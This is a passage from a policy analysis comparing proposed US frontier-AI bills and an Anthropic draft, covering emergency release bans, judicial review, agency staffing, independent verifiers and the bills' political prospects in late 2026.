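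Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The second claim depends on what counts as current law. Congress has never given the department a clear power to block a release inside the United States, so the draft would add to its authority there. But it would also reduce the department's authority if it barred officials from using export letters like the one in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in whether such letters are barred, but it also has a fair reason to want a judge involved, having just lost two products without a hearing.

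The draft would also override some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny.

### An unconfirmed official and a small staff

The July FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary. This official would write the rules, receive the incident reports and license the IVOs. Other under secretaries in the department, including the head of BIS, need Senate confirmation. The Constitution lets Congress allow department heads to appoint officials they supervise, so the arrangement is probably lawful. But senators would lose a chance to question the person who decides how the law works in practice.

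Two provisions in the bill partly make up for the lack of Senate confirmation for the Under Secretary. The Secretary, whom the Senate confirms, would issue the emergency orders, and the Under Secretary could write only a narrow set of rules, after taking public comments. However, because the Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary alone, the Secretary could probably dismiss the Under Secretary easily too. This is a realistic worry for a regulator that may have to deliver unwelcome findings, since the White House removed a CAISI director after four days in April 2026.

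*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, objects that the bill sets up this office in a single line of its definitions, then requires it to do most of the implementation work within 180 days. Three of its tasks are full regulations: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for IVOs, and a test for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to count. After President Biden's October 2023 order, BIS had almost 15 months to finish one reporting rule but did not. The new office would have six months to write three, and would have to hire its staff in that time.

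The SAFE AI Act would need even more people, because it relies on government evaluators. CAISI's present budget could pay for roughly 40 employees. Assigning five evaluators to each of the five developers with testing agreements would take up 25 of them, leaving about 15 to write standards and do other work. An 18-month delay would give officials time to hire, but the emergency power, which most needs expert staff from the first day, would take effect first.

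### Courts in an emergency

The obvious objection to Anthropic's draft is that a judge may be too slow, since a dangerous model could reach many people before a ruling. The Pentagon case offers some support. Judge Lin moved quickly, but she still blocked the designation 23 days after Defense Secretary Hegseth made it formal. Federal judges can also issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, though judging technical claims about hacking that quickly would be harder.

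The FRONTIER Act avoids the delay by letting the Secretary act first. But a developer could then lose a product for 45 days over a preliminary determination, which is a long time, especially if the hearing has no fixed date. Many rivals would release a new model in the meantime.

Congress has previously let officials act quickly, subject to early court review. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can approve emergency wiretapping but must apply to a judge within seven days. A similar rule for AI would have let Lutnick stop Fable 5 on June 12 but required him to bring his evidence to court by June 19. He could have shown classified intelligence to the judge privately, and Anthropic could have responded to the rest of the evidence. This seems better than either proposal, provided judges had technical advisers who worked for neither side.

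### Trade secrets and industry influence

Outside testing gives more people access to valuable secrets, including details of safeguards that could help an attacker. The July FRONTIER Act would let developers redact trade secrets and security information from their published reports but would give the IVO the full records. IVOs could hire subcontractors for specialized work, which would increase the chance of a leak. The IVO would remain responsible for that work. Federal evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would face criminal penalties under an existing law if they disclosed trade secrets.

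A verifier paid by a developer may also be reluctant to upset its customer. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, disagrees. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes." Competition could improve testing, or it could reward the most lenient verifiers, as it did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this through licensing, a ban on material misrepresentations in reports, and a yearly study of IVOs' independence by Congress's auditors.

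IVOs would have wide discretion, because they would decide whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk." An IVO that expected a model to cure diseases might accept a considerable chance of disaster, while another might reject the same model.

Groups as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies want the government to set the standards instead. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), they asked for mandatory standards, compulsory independent evaluations and no weakening of stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands. Trahan's revised bill would not weaken stronger state laws, but it lacks binding standards.

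When the sponsors released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, Maloy said that it would give companies "clear rules" and that developers should be able to show they have done their homework before releasing a powerful system. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the July FRONTIER Act would leave smaller developers largely alone. Neither statement addresses the concern about who pays the verifiers, though the SAFE AI Act avoids it by using government staff.

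### Prospects after the November elections

In mid-September, before the elections, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing his own kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI, but senators doubted that any of the proposals would advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

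Senators were also negotiating a broader agreement. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the Secretary of Commerce might gain the power to ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

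Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports on their plans for AI. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats can schedule hearings and votes on their own. To pass a law, they would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump hesitated in May over even a voluntary review, so he seems unlikely to welcome the MONITOR Act.

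Republican support is therefore essential, but the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor and the revised FRONTIER Act has none that Hashim and colleagues could name. Some Republicans do want to act. Moran has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which limited state laws, attracted three Republicans, which suggests that a deal may again depend on whether the bill limits state laws.

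Meanwhile, the White House is moving toward outside audits without a new law. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the companies comply, they will have less reason to resist a bill that requires audits, but the administration may see less need for one.

All three bills also pose a difficulty for Democrats because they would give new power to a department led by Howard Lutnick. He is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, as lawmakers investigate how Nvidia chips may have reached China through Megaspeed. Senator Cantwell has already accused his department of resisting tighter controls. Lawmakers who distrust Lutnick may want to require a firm hearing date or early review by a judge, to limit what he can do alone, before they give him the power to stop a model.
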